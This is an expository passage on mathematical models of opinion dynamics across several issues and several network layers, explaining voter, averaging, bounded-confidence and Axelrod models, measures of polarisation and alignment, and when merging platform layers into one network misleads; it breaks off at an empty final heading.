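# Opinion dynamics on several issues across several platforms: whether platforms can host different issues, and what that does to polarisation

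## What does it mean to hold several opinions on a layered network?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people influence one another's views and how those changes affect opinion across a whole population. Physicists, mathematicians, sociologists and computer scientists all study it, mostly by building simple models. Such a model consists of agents (simulated people who hold opinions), a network of links that determines who can influence whom, and a rule for how agents update their opinions after contact. The modeller chooses the starting opinions, applies the rule many times and observes what opinions the population ends up with.

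Most models follow a single opinion on a single network. But people hold views on many issues at once, such as taxes and migration, and discuss them at work, at home and on several social media platforms. Platforms can differ in which issues people discuss there and how much they discuss each one. Researchers who model this reuse the update rules of the simpler models, so those rules come first.

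### Three update rules

The simplest rule is copying. In the voter model, which Holley and Liggett proposed in 1975, each agent holds one of two opinions, written +1 and −1. At each step, one randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour (an agent it is linked to). Suppose Ana holds +1 and has three neighbours, one at +1 and two at −1. When she is chosen, she switches to −1 with probability 2/3. According to *Opinion dynamics*, a 2026 review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, repeated copying in a finite population ends in consensus, because no agent can change opinion once everyone agrees. Chance decides which opinion wins. If all agents have equally many neighbours, an opinion that starts with 30% of the agents wins in 30% of runs.

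Many opinions are matters of degree, and the DeGroot model treats them that way. An opinion is now a number, say between 0 and 1, and each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion at step t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to agent j. Weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.2, her two neighbours' opinions are 0.4 and 0.9, and she weighs all three equally. Her next opinion is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5. If every agent influences every other, directly or through other agents, and each keeps some weight on their own view, repeated averaging always leads to consensus, however far apart the agents began.

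Real societies do not converge on everything, and bounded confidence is one explanation of why averaging might not produce consensus. An agent with bounded confidence listens only to those whose opinions lie within some distance ε of its own. If Ana holds opinion 0.2 and has a bound of 0.3, she listens to her neighbour at 0.4 but not the one at 0.9, so she moves to (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. This is the Hegselmann–Krause version, in which all agents update at once. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch version, agents meet in pairs and, if their opinions are close enough, each moves part of the way towards the other. With a step of one quarter, Ana and her nearer neighbour would move to 0.25 and 0.35, while a meeting with the farther one would change nothing. The outcome depends largely on the size of the bound. In a very large Deffuant–Weisbuch population whose opinions start out evenly spread between 0 and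 1, complete consensus requires an ε above 0.5. With smaller bounds, some agents end up in separate clusters, too far apart to influence each other.

All three rules either pull agents together or leave them where they are. None of them can move an agent beyond the initial range of opinions, so a population of moderates stays moderate. To produce extremists, modellers add mechanisms such as distancing, where an agent moves away from views it finds too remote, or directional updating, where hearing a like-minded view pushes an agent further in the direction it already leaned.

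Bounded confidence is an abrupt form of what sociologists call homophily, the tendency of people to interact more with those who already agree with them. A smoother version makes contact between dissimilar people rarer without ruling it out. In Mäs and Flache's model, as Starnini and colleagues describe it, opinions run from −1 to 1, and the similarity of two agents runs from 0 (opposite ends) to 1 (identical). The chance that two agents meet is proportional to their similarity raised to a power h. For example, an agent at 1 has a similarity of 1 to a neighbour at 1 and 0.5 to a neighbour at 0. With h = 0, it meets both equally often. With h = 1, it meets the like-minded neighbour two times in three, and with h = 3, eight times in nine. Homophily can also change the network itself, when agents drop links to those who disagree with them and form links with those who agree.

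### From one opinion to a list of opinions

When there are several issues, an agent's opinion is a vector with one number per issue. In *Ideological polarization in static networks* (2025), the sign of each number is the agent's stance and its size is the agent's conviction. If the issues are higher taxes and more migration, an agent with opinion (+0.9, −0.1) strongly supports the first and slightly opposes the second.

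If nothing connected the entries of the vector, the modeller could just as well run a separate single-issue model for each. One possible connection is cross-issue coupling, where an opinion on one issue shifts an opinion on another, as when somebody who turns against a government's tax plans starts to doubt its migration policy too. Bounded confidence also connects the issues when the distance between two agents combines their differences on all of them, and that distance depends on how the modeller weights each issue. For example, agents at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3) differ by 0.1 on the first issue and by 0.6 on the second. The average difference is 0.35 with equal weights and 0.15 with nine tenths of the weight on the first issue, so under a bound of 0.3 the agents influence each other only in the second case. In *Bounded-Confidence Models of Multidimensional Opinions with Topic-Weighted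 Discordance* (2025), such weighted distances lead to significantly different outcomes from independent single-issue models when opinions on the issues start out correlated.

Even a weak connection between issues can change opinions. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Abedinzadeh and Akyol, 2026) gives an example with two agents, two issues and one information source, whose position is 1 on both issues. The agents average their opinions with each other's, keep some attachment to a fixed innate opinion, and give the source more weight the closer it is to their own views. On the first issue, both have an innate opinion of 0, as far from the source as possible. If only distance on the first issue determined the source's weight there, the source would have no influence and both agents would settle at 0. In the example, the second issue, on which one agent's innate opinion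 is halfway to the source, counts for 5% of the distance. The source then has some influence, and under the paper's equations both agents settle at about 0.45 on the first issue.

### From one network to several

People also meet in more than one place, which a multiplex network represents with several layers. Every agent appears in every layer, but the links differ from layer to layer. *Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) gives platforms and social contexts as examples of layers in social networks. The merged network pools the links of all layers, so two agents are linked in it if they are linked in at least one layer.

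How much information is lost by merging the layers depends partly on edge overlap, the extent to which the same pairs of agents are linked in more than one layer. Battiston, Nicosia and colleagues (2016), in *Layered social influence promotes multiculturality in the Axelrod model*, measure overlap as the average fraction of layers in which a pair is linked, counting only pairs with at least one link. With two layers and five linked pairs, only one of which is linked in both layers, the overlap is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6. With M layers, the overlap ranges from 1/M, when no pair is linked in more than one layer, to 1, when all layers are identical.

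Layers in real networks can overlap little. Battiston, Nicosia and Latora (2013), in *Structural measures for multiplex networks*, analysed 78 members of an Indonesian terrorist network, with layers for trust, joint operations, communication and business. They counted 911 links between 623 pairs, an overlap of 0.37, where the lowest possible value with four layers is 0.25.

The same study introduced a measure of participation, which describes how evenly one agent's links are spread over the layers:

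P_i = M/(M − 1) × (1 − Σ_α (k_i^α / o_i)²)

In this formula k_i^α is the number of links that agent i has in layer α, and o_i is its total over all layers. The result is 0 for an agent with all its links in one layer and 1 for an agent with equally many in each. Two members of the network had 25 links each, not counting the sparse business layer. One had 23 in operations, one in trust and one in communication, which gives a participation of 1.5 × (1 − 531/625), or about 0.23. The other had similar numbers in all three layers and scored 0.915. Although they have the same number of links, only the second is well placed to carry a view from one layer to another.

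### A layer as an issue, a layer as a platform

A layer can stand for an issue or for a platform, and the choice determines how many opinions an agent has. Peng and Porter (2022) discuss both cases in *A Majority-Vote Model On Multiplex Networks with Community Structure*. If layers are types of relationship, such as online and offline contact or LinkedIn and Facebook friendship, it is reasonable to give a person the same opinion in all of them. If layers are topics, a person can hold a different opinion in each.

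Their own model has the first kind of layer. Each agent holds one opinion, +1 or −1, and checks the majority among its neighbours in each of two layers. When the two majorities conflict, the agent sides with the layer it favours with probability 1 − f₂, where f₂ is at most 0.5. At f₂ = 0.2 it follows that layer 80% of the time, and at 0.5 it follows each layer equally often. Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* that when each agent keeps one state across all layers, a layered network is equivalent to a single network with links of several colours. In *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks* (2026), too, the layers stand for online and in-person contact or for different social media platforms.

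In Battiston and colleagues' model of cultural diversity, each layer is an issue. One layer links agents who discuss sport with each other, another links those who discuss religion, and a third links those who discuss politics. Two agents who talk about sport and politics but never about religion cannot change each other's religion, whereas they could if the layers were merged into one network. Abedinzadeh and Akyol likewise give each issue its own matrix of influence weights. *Signed DeGroot-Friedkin Dynamics with Interdependent Topics* (2026) uses a milder variant, in which an agent's trust in its own opinion changes with the issue but the relative weights it gives to others' opinions stay fixed.

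Social media fit neither reading neatly. A platform carries many issues, and an issue turns up on many platforms, in unequal amounts. A table of issue shares can hold this case. Each row is an issue, each column is a layer, and each entry is the fraction of the influence on that issue that reaches agents through that layer, so every row adds up to 1. With invented figures:

| Issue | Platform A | Platform B |
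|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Migration | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose Ana's neighbours on platform A average 0.9 on both issues and her neighbours on platform B average 0.1 on both. The combined view that reaches her on taxes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. On migration it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The same contacts pull her towards a high value on taxes and a low one on migration because each issue in effect has its own network, which combines the two platforms using the shares in that issue's row. A platform's share measures its influence on opinions about an issue, so the share might be small even if the platform carries most of the posts about that issue.

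The two readings are special cases of one table. A single row with several columns is one issue on several platforms, as in Peng and Porter's model. A table with exactly one 1 in every row and every column, and zeros elsewhere, gives each issue its own layer, as in the layered Axelrod model of Battiston and colleagues. If all rows are identical, every issue has the same blend of networks. Rows that differ without giving each issue its own layer are the harder case.

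### Consensus, fragmentation, polarisation and alignment

Consensus on an issue means that all agents hold the same opinion. For a yes-or-no question, closeness to consensus is usually measured by the share of agents in the majority. This measure can mislead when agents can also be neutral. Starnini and colleagues compare a population that is 85% against a proposal and 15% for it with one that is 80% neutral and has 10% on each side. The first has the larger majority, but the disagreements in the second are smaller.

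Fragmentation means that agents form many separate opinion groups, which need not be extreme. Researchers can measure it with the effective number of opinions, which political scientists devised for counting parties. It equals 1/Σp², where p is the share of agents holding each opinion. Three equal groups give 3, while groups of 50%, 25% and 25% give about 2.7 because unequal group sizes lower the number.

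Polarisation is a state with two well-separated camps on one issue. A common measure is the normalised standard deviation, which is twice the standard deviation of the opinions divided by the length of the scale. It is 0 at consensus and 1 when half the agents sit at each end. An even spread along the scale scores about 0.58, which Starnini and colleagues propose as a sensible line between consensus and polarisation. Because the measure depends on spread and not on the number of camps, two quite different distributions can get the same score, and scholars don't agree on how to rank the cases between the extremes. Battiston and colleagues use "polarised" differently, for a society of many coexisting cultural groups, which is fragmentation in the terms above.

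Issue alignment is correlation between opinions on different issues, so that one opinion predicts another. The ordinary correlation coefficient measures it. It takes at least two issues, so no single-issue model can produce it. Two imaginary towns of four agents each show how it differs from polarisation:

| Agent | Town 1: taxes | Town 1: migration | Town 2: taxes | Town 2: migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
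| Ana | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cara | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In both towns each issue splits the agents evenly between the two extremes, so polarisation is at its maximum of 1 on both taxes and migration. The correlation between the issues is 0 in Town 1 and 1 in Town 2. A survey that asked about one issue at a time would give the same results in both towns. Opinions can also be aligned without being very polarised. For example, agents at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) on a scale from −1 to 1 are perfectly aligned but barely disagree. In simulations of larger populations by Baumann and colleagues, which the review by Starnini and colleagues reproduces, two runs ended with very similar distributions of opinion on each topic, but only one had any correlation between the topics.

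Alignment removes partial agreement. In Town 1, four of the six possible pairs agree on one issue and disagree on the other. In Town 2, two pairs agree on both issues and the other four agree on neither. Ana and Cara would be allies in Town 1 on a platform that carried only migration, but in Town 2 they would be opponents on any platform.

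## Does it matter that people meet on several networks instead of one?

Suppose people discuss a single issue, such as taxes, on two platforms. A modeller can keep the two networks separate, or merge their links into one network and run an ordinary single-network model on it. Merging is simpler, and for some update rules it gives the same results. For others it gives the wrong amount of disagreement, time to consensus or final state.

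### Where merging is exact

The clearest case is repeated averaging. Let s_α be layer α's issue share, and let w_ij^α be the weight that agent i gives to agent j within that layer. Averaging over all layers at once then gives

x_i(t+1) = Σ_α s_α Σ_j w_ij^α x_j(t) = Σ_j (Σ_α s_α w_ij^α) x_j(t)

The bracket on the right is a single number for each pair of agents. A merged network with those numbers as its weights therefore reproduces the layered model exactly at every step, as long as the layer weights stay fixed and do not depend on anyone's opinion.

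The merged network has to have the right weights, though. Suppose Ana has one neighbour on platform A and nine on platform B, and each platform supplies half of the influence on her. Her neighbour on A then has a weight of 1/2, and each neighbour on B has a weight of 1/18. Pooling the ten links and treating them equally would instead give each a weight of 1/10. Battiston and colleagues describe a merged network that weights each link by the number of layers (here, platforms) on which the two agents are connected. Those weights are also wrong for Ana, because they don't depend on how many neighbours she has on each platform.

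If everyone uses both platforms, the voter model behaves the same way on them as on a single, suitably weighted network. Suppose an agent picks a platform at random and then copies a random neighbour there. If it has four neighbours on each platform, and one person is a neighbour on both, it copies that person with probability 1/4 and each of the other six with probability 1/8. These probabilities never change, so a merged network gives the same results as the two platforms if it uses them, but not if it treats all seven neighbours alike.

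The layers here can be merged into one network without changing the dynamics, but the merged network can still behave very differently from either layer. *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks* analyses agents who are penalised for differing from their neighbours, so each agent's best choice is the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. If at least one layer alone would reach consensus from any starting opinions, the merged network does too. The consensus opinion then lies between the two that the separate layers would have produced.

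Merging the networks can speed up agreement a great deal. Suppose five agents form a ring, with each linked to its two neighbours on the first layer and to the other two agents on the second. On either layer alone, disagreement shrinks in the long run to about 0.81 of its size at each step. In the merged network, all the agents are linked to each other and the factor is 0.25. After five steps, about 35% of the disagreement could remain on a single layer, compared with 0.1% on the merged network. Merging can also slow agreement slightly if some agents are much more prominent on one layer than on the other. In a six-agent example of this kind, the factor was 0.693 for the merged network, compared with 0.684 and 0.534 for its layers.

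Joining layers can also create a consensus that was missing. The same study simulated opinions on real contact data from 72 high-school students, with Facebook friendships as one layer and face-to-face contact, weighted by its duration, as the other. Face-to-face contact alone did not lead to consensus, but combining it with the Facebook layer did. This is weak evidence of how common the effect is, because the students were selected so that the face-to-face layer would not reach consensus by itself.

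### Moving back and forth between layers

People rarely look at all their platforms at once. If agents average opinions over one platform's network and then over the other's, the outcome can differ from averaging over both together. *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks* gives an example in which five agents reach consensus on either network alone and on the two merged, but not when they strictly alternate between the two.

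This happens because of four of the links. On the first layer, agent 3's only neighbour is agent 1, and agent 5's only neighbour is agent 4. On the second layer, agent 1's only neighbour is agent 5, and agent 4's only neighbour is agent 3. If agent 1 starts at 0.9 and agent 4 at 0.1, then after a step on the first layer, agent 3 holds 0.9 and agent 5 holds 0.1. After a step on the second layer, agent 1 has taken 0.1 from agent 5, and agent 4 has taken 0.9 from agent 3. Agents 1 and 4 have swapped opinions, and they will swap again in every later round.

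The example depends on agents who give no weight to their own current opinion. If each agent gave its own opinion even a little weight, the swap would be incomplete, the gap would shrink in every round, and the group would reach consensus. So alternation probably rarely prevents consensus among people who give their own opinions some weight.

Alternation can also change the opinion the group settles on, even without a contrived case like a perfect swap. In another example from the same study, three agents average their opinions over two layers. The third agent starts at 1 and the other two at 0. The first layer alone leads to a consensus at 0.33, and the second alone to one at 0.25. A merged network that weights the layers equally settles at about 0.27. Strict alternation leads to 0.40, which is higher than either layer produces alone. Merging the layers would therefore underestimate the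 third agent's influence by about a third.

### When only some people use both platforms

So far every agent has been on every layer. Real platforms share only some of their users, and Diakonova, Nicosia and colleagues (2015), in *Irreducibility of multilayer network dynamics*, built this into the voter model. A fraction q of the agents on each layer are also on the other, and the rest use one layer only. Each update has three steps:

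1. Choose one of the two layers at random.
2. Choose a random agent on that layer and let it copy the opinion of a random neighbour there.
3. If the agent is also on the other layer, give its copy there the same new opinion.

If Ana uses both platforms and adopts opinion −1 from Ben on platform A, her opinion on platform B immediately becomes −1 too. Cara, who is connected to Ana only on platform B, can then copy it from her. Opinions can pass between the two platforms only through people who use both.

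In their simulations, each layer was a random network of 1,000 agents with four neighbours each. They ran the model from 100,000 random starting states for each setting, varying q and the edge overlap. The edge overlap is the fraction of pairs linked in at least one layer that are linked in both, so it ranges from 0 (no shared links) to 1 (identical layers).

One outcome was the share of links that join agents with different opinions. In a large random network the voter model does not head straight for consensus. It hovers around a steady level of disagreement until chance tips it to one side. For a single network in which agents have μ neighbours on average, theory puts that level at

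ρ = (μ − 2) / (3(μ − 1))

With q = 0, the layers are separate networks with μ = 4, and the share of disagreeing links, ρ, is 2/9, or 0.22. With q = 1 and no overlap, every agent has eight different neighbours, and ρ is 6/21, or 0.286. Between these extremes, ρ rises steadily with q because having more neighbours sustains more disagreement.

With high overlap, the share ρ rises and then falls as q increases. For two identical layers, ρ is 0.22 both at q = 0, where the layers are separate, and at q = 1, where every agent meets the same four people on both. At q = 0.5, an agent on both layers has four neighbours on each, but only half of those neighbours are themselves on both. The rest are different people on each layer, who can hold different opinions, so the agent has about six distinct neighbours. Agents on one layer have four, so the average is μ = 5, which gives ρ = 0.25. The merging formula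 used for that figure tends to overestimate ρ somewhat, but the simulations show the same rise and fall.

The time to consensus changed more sharply. It was longest when very few agents used both layers, even longer than when none did. As the share of such agents, q, grew further, the time fell exponentially. The peak appeared at every level of overlap and in networks of different sizes.

When two layers share no agents, each drifts to its own consensus, and about half the time the two opinions are opposite. The process stops there because no one disagrees with anyone on their own layer. A few shared agents make this outcome impossible, since an agent cannot hold +1 on one layer and −1 on the other. But with so few, the layers still behave almost independently and lean towards opposite opinions about half the time. One layer then has to reverse completely before the process can stop, and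 only the few shared agents can pass on the influence that reverses it. With more shared agents, the layers lean opposite ways less often and reversals are quicker.

Diakonova and colleagues tested whether a single network could reproduce these results by merging the layers in the two standard ways. The first keeps both copies of a shared agent as separate members and gives each copy the neighbours from both layers. The second fuses the copies into one. The first better matched the share of disagreeing links and the second better matched the time to consensus, but neither reproduced the peak at low q. The team also calculated the average number of neighbours a single network would need to produce the simulated disagreement, and found that it depended on overlap in a complicated, non-linear way. They concluded that no simple single-layer equivalent exists, which is the "irreducibility" in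 their title.

Meeting on several networks instead of one makes a fairly small difference to the amount of disagreement, which ranges only from 0.22 to 0.286. It matters more for the time to consensus, where merging the networks into one leaves out the main effect. The conditions under which merging works badly are also ordinary. Diakonova and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures from 2013 showing that between 30% and 70% of the users of one social network also had an account on another. Battiston and colleagues note that participation in many real networks falls in the range where the model sustains most disagreement, and they suggest that social systems might organise themselves to preserve a variety of opinions. The match in ranges is weak evidence for that, because many other things determine how many platforms people join.

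### When the delay becomes permanent

In the plain voter model, disagreement between the layers always ends eventually. *Joint effect of ageing and multilayer structure prevents ordering* (Artime, Fernández-Gracia and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can last if agents become less likely to reconsider an opinion the longer they have held it. In the basic version, an agent that last changed its mind about 100 steps ago has about a 1% chance of reconsidering at the next step.

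On a single network, ageing of this kind still leads to consensus. On two layers with few shared agents, some runs became stuck. Each layer moved towards a different opinion, and its members grew more set in their views. The shared agents sided with one layer and became a permanent minority on the other. If a fifth of agents are shared (q = 0.2), the layer they side with is unanimous, and about 80% of agents on the other layer hold the opposite view. When everyone on a layer is linked to everyone else, a fraction 2q(1 − q) of the links on that other layer, or 32%, still connect people who disagree.

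In these fully connected layers, the trap disappeared and consensus always followed once q exceeded about 0.27. Results on random networks were similar. The trap was harder to fall into when the best-connected agents on one layer were also the best-connected on the other, because many others copy them and they pull both layers the same way. Neither ageing nor layering produced the trap by itself. A model that merged the layers into one network would therefore predict consensus where the layered model has a lasting split. Both layers follow identical rules, so the split does not come from platforms favouring different opinions.

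### Majorities within layers

Merging several platforms into one network matters less when people copy a random neighbour, because the chance of adopting an opinion rises in proportion to the number of neighbours who hold it. Majority rules don't have this property, so merging can change what a person does. Suppose Ana has three neighbours on each of two platforms. All three hold +1 on platform A, while one holds +1 and two hold −1 on platform B. In the merged network, four of her six neighbours hold +1, so she adopts +1. If she looks at each platform separately, the two majorities disagree, and her opinion depends on how she resolves the conflict.

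Choi and Goh (2018), in *Majority-vote dynamics on multiplex networks*, compared two rules for how an agent responds to the majorities on two layers. Under the AND rule, an agent adopts the majority opinion only if it is the same on both layers, and otherwise keeps its own. Under the OR rule, it picks one layer at random and follows the majority there. If Ana's two layers had opposite majorities, she would keep her current opinion under AND but be equally likely to adopt either opinion under OR. Peng and Porter's agents instead lean towards a favoured layer. In all versions of Choi and Goh's model, agents also do the opposite of what the rule prescribes with some probability, called noise.

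Simulations with 100,000 agents compared both rules with a single layer and with a merged network in which agents had twice as many neighbours. Consensus under the OR rule fell between the two, so a single-layer model would underestimate agreement and a merged one would overestimate it. At low noise, the AND rule led to slightly more consensus than even the merged network, because agents who wait for both layers to agree are hard to sway. But this consensus broke down at a lower level of noise than in the merged network.

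The AND rule is also slower. With four neighbours per layer and a noise level of 0.1, the OR rule settled after about 32 rounds of updates and the AND rule after about 4,000. After 128 rounds, there was substantial consensus under OR and almost none under AND, although AND ended with more consensus than OR. If real opinions change over months and new events keep disturbing them, the earlier result may be more relevant than the final one.

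Choi and Goh also found that consensus under the AND rule can collapse abruptly as noise rises, rather than gradually as in the other models. With four neighbours per layer, the jump came at a noise level of about 0.15. This result is fragile. The jump appeared when agents had an even number of neighbours, which makes ties possible, and it vanished under two variants of the rule that let agents facing a tie change their minds more easily. In networks where the number of neighbours varied between agents, the jump was smaller.

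### Different tolerance on different layers

Bounded confidence is also non-linear, since an agent ignores anyone whose opinion is too far from its own. If the bound is the same in every layer, merging the layers still works as long as the merged network records how often each pair meets. Merging becomes a problem when people tolerate more disagreement in some settings than in others, for example more from family than from strangers online.

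Antonopoulos and Shang (2017), in *Opinion formation in multiplex networks with general initial distributions*, analysed this for the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. The most tolerant layer has the full bound ε. Every other layer has a stricter bound, α_i ε, where α_i is below 1, and p_i is the fraction of meetings that take place in layer i. For agents on an endless line whose opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, they give the bound needed for consensus as

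ε_c = 1 / (2 Σ_i p_i α_i)

With a single layer, the threshold is 0.5, the familiar value. Adding a second layer with equally many meetings and α = 0.6 lowers the sum to 0.8 and raises the threshold to 0.625. With four equally busy layers, three of which have α = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. Shang had derived the same formula in 2015, and Battiston and colleagues cite both studies as showing that layers hinder consensus. But even if the formula is right, the threshold rises because of the stricter bounds, not the number of layers. If every α_i were 1, it would stay at 0.5 for any number of layers.

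Simulations by Antonopoulos and Shang give further reason to doubt that extra layers raise the threshold for consensus. They used four-layer networks of 8 to 256 agents, built as lattices, small-world networks and networks with a few very well-connected agents. In all of them, the share of runs that ended in consensus jumped at a confidence bound of about 0.5, the same value as for a single layer. This does not contradict their theory for networks more complex than a line, where they had proved only an upper limit on the threshold, of at least 0.75 for evenly spread opinions.

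This is expected when neighbours have a link in every layer, as they do on the line and on the lattices. Two neighbours who are too far apart for the strict layers, but whose opinions differ by less than ε, will eventually meet on the most tolerant layer and influence each other there, so the strict layers only slow them down. The argument fails for a pair whose only link is in a strict layer. With low edge overlap there are many such pairs, and a merged network that applied the most tolerant bound to all of them would let people influence each other even if they never could in the layered model.

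Sometimes the number of layers makes no difference because the starting opinions determine the outcome. Suppose half the agents start between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1. Members of opposite camps start at least 0.8 apart, so if the confidence bound is below 0.8, neither camp can influence the other on any number of layers.

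## What happens when each layer carries exactly one issue?

In the layered model of cultural diversity by Battiston and colleagues, each issue has its own network. It modifies a much-studied model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

### Axelrod's original rule

Axelrod (1995) set out to explain why people's beliefs and habits stay different even though people who interact tend to become more alike. According to *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, he used language as an illustration. People talk more to those who speak as they do, and talking makes their speech even more similar.

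In the model, each agent holds an opinion on each of F issues and has q possible opinions to choose from on each. The opinions are labels, like the names of religions, so opinion 3 is no closer to opinion 4 than to opinion 9. Agents start with random opinions, and the model then repeats three steps:

1. Choose two linked agents at random.
2. Let them interact with a probability equal to the fraction of issues on which they agree.
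3. If they interact, choose an issue on which they disagree and let one agent copy the other's opinion on it.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on politics and religion but not on sport. They interact with probability 2/3, and after that they agree on everything. If they agreed on nothing, they would never interact. The process stops when every linked pair agrees on all issues or on none.

Agreement on one issue therefore makes influence on the others possible. This is the only connection between issues in the model. An agent's opinion on one issue does not directly affect its opinion on another, unlike in a magnetism-inspired model described in the 2026 review by Battiston and colleagues.

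Whether the population ends up uniform or diverse depends mainly on q, the number of possible opinions on each issue. When q is small, most neighbours have something in common at the start and one culture (a full list of opinions) takes over, but when q is large, most have nothing in common and never interact. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani (2000), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*, found a sharp threshold between these outcomes, at about 300 possible opinions for ten issues on a square grid. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003), in *Global culture*, put it at only about 50 for a similar set-up. Most of the gap comes from how the two teams drew the starting opinions. Klemm and colleagues made all opinions equally likely, whereas Castellano and colleagues made some much more common than others. At Castellano and colleagues' threshold, two agents start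 with the same opinion on an issue about one time in 61, as they would with 61 equally likely opinions.

Adding issues has the opposite effect, because it makes it easier for two agents to find common ground, as *Weighted Axelrod model* (2023) notes. If each issue has ten possible opinions, two random agents agree on at least one of three issues 27% of the time, and on at least one of ten issues 65% of the time. The number of stable cultural regions in Axelrod's simulations also fell as the number of issues rose.

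### One layer per issue

Besides giving each issue its own layer, Battiston and colleagues change how agents judge similarity. The probability that agents i and j interact is now

ω_ij = (1/F) Σ_f a_ij^f δ(s_i^f, s_j^f)

Here a_ij^f is 1 if the two have a link in layer f and 0 otherwise, and δ is 1 if they hold the same opinion on issue f and 0 otherwise. An agreement counts only if it concerns an issue that the two agents discuss with each other. Each update has four steps:

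1. Choose an agent i at random.
2. Choose a random neighbour j among all the agents linked to i in at least one layer.
3. Let them interact with probability ω_ij.
4. If they interact, choose at random one of the layers that link them and give j the opinion that i holds on that issue.

Suppose Ana and Ben discuss sport and politics but not religion. They agree on politics and religion and disagree on sport. The original rule would have them interact with probability 2/3. Under the layered rule their agreement on religion doesn't count, so the probability is 1/3. When they do interact, the rule picks sport half of the time, and Ben then takes Ana's view of it. (If it picks politics, nothing changes. This slows the layered model down but does not affect where it can stop.)

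The process ends when every linked pair agrees on either none or all of the issues they discuss. Formally, ω_ij = 0 or ω_ij = o_ij, where o_ij is the fraction of layers that link the two agents. Ana and Ben could agree on sport and politics forever while belonging to different religions, provided they don't discuss religion. In the original model, neighbours cannot remain partly alike.

### What the simulations found

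The simulated population had 625 agents and ten layers, each a random network in which agents had four neighbours on average. Battiston and colleagues started with ten identical layers and then rewired each link in each layer at random with probability p. More rewiring means less edge overlap. Their formula for the overlap simplifies to

o ≈ 1 / (1 − p^F + Fp)

With ten layers, overlap falls from 1 with no rewiring to 0.2 at p = 0.4 and to 0.1 when every link is rewired. The outcome measured is the share of agents in the largest connected group whose members agree on all ten issues. The comparison case uses the original rule on the merged network.

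When the layers are identical, the two models give the same results, and diversity appears only if each issue has more than about 125 to 140 possible opinions. *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* (Campos, Reia and Fontanari, 2025) gives a way to translate such numbers into opinions on a continuous scale, where agents treat two opinions as the same if they differ by at most d. Having q possible opinions corresponds to the d for which q = 1/(d(2 − d)). For q = 140, d is about 0.0036, so people would have to treat a difference of half a percent of the scale as a disagreement.

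As overlap falls, the merged network becomes denser, with 20 neighbours per agent at an overlap of 0.2, so agents find common ground more easily and diversity requires even more possible opinions. In the layered model, diversity requires fewer possible opinions as overlap falls. Below a critical overlap, which Battiston and colleagues put at about 2/F, or 0.2 for ten layers, the population stays diverse even if each issue has only two possible opinions. Merging the layers gives the wrong final state here, whereas in the voter model on partly shared layers it mainly gave the wrong time to consensus.

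### A link in one layer has no effect

Two people linked in only one layer never change each other's opinions. Suppose Ana and Dev are linked only in the politics layer, one of ten. If they agree on politics, they interact one time in ten, but politics is the only issue the rule can pick, so Dev receives an opinion he already holds. If they disagree on politics, ω is 0 and they never interact. Dev might still change his mind about politics, but only because of somebody else.

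If they also share the sport layer and agree on exactly one of the two issues, they interact with probability 1/10, and half of those interactions concern the issue on which they differ. They eventually agree on both unless other neighbours change their opinions first. Half of the pairs that share both layers start out agreeing on exactly one issue if each issue has two possible opinions, and 18% do if it has ten. The other pairs agree on both issues or neither, and cannot influence each other unless someone else changes one of their opinions.

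At the lowest possible overlap, 1/F, no pair shares more than one layer. No agent can then influence any other, so the final state is the random starting state, and any diversity in it was there from the start.

At the critical overlap of 0.2, which corresponds to p = 0.4, each original link survives in about six of the ten layers, and its other four copies become new links in single layers. Linked pairs therefore share two layers on average, but about one in five shares six or so, while the rest share only one and cannot influence each other. On any one layer, an agent has on average 2.4 links that can carry influence, down from 4. About 9% of agents have none, so they never change their opinion on that issue.

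The outcome measure magnifies such gaps, because an agent belongs to the largest group only if it matches the others on all ten issues. If 95% of agents held the majority opinion on each issue, and the exceptions were independent across issues, only about 60% would hold it on all ten. So near the critical overlap, the largest group can be fairly small even when agents broadly agree on each issue.

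### If similarity covered every issue

Agents linked in only one layer cannot influence each other, because they judge similarity only on the issues they discuss. Ana and Dev, linked only on politics, might disagree there but agree on six of the other nine issues. If all opinions counted, they would interact with probability 0.6, and one would soon copy the other's politics. With two possible opinions on each of the ten issues, two random agents disagree on everything only once in 1,024 cases, so nearly every linked pair could then influence each other from the start.

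*Triadic and assortative structure of absorbing states in the Axelrod model* (Boudourides, 2026) proves that, in the original model, if all agents on a connected network start with the same opinion on just one issue, they always end in consensus on every issue. The shared opinion never changes, so neighbours always have something in common. The same reasoning applies to a layered network if similarity covers all issues. Every layer that is itself a connected network would then end in consensus, however low the overlap. By contrast, under Battiston and colleagues' rule, a universally shared opinion on religion counts towards similarity only for pairs who discuss religion.

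So the finding that diversity appears for any number of possible opinions depends heavily on this modelling choice. The choice has some justification, because people often don't know what a colleague thinks about subjects they never discuss, and a similarity they don't know about can hardly encourage them to talk. But people also guess one another's views from dress, speech or an online profile. Oddly, the rule also means that two people who discuss only politics can never persuade each other about politics. If such pairs had even a small chance of influencing each other when they disagree, links that exist in only one layer would start to matter and agreement could spread through each layer. Battiston and colleagues report no simulations that add this chance or let people guess each other's views.

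### Resistance to random changes

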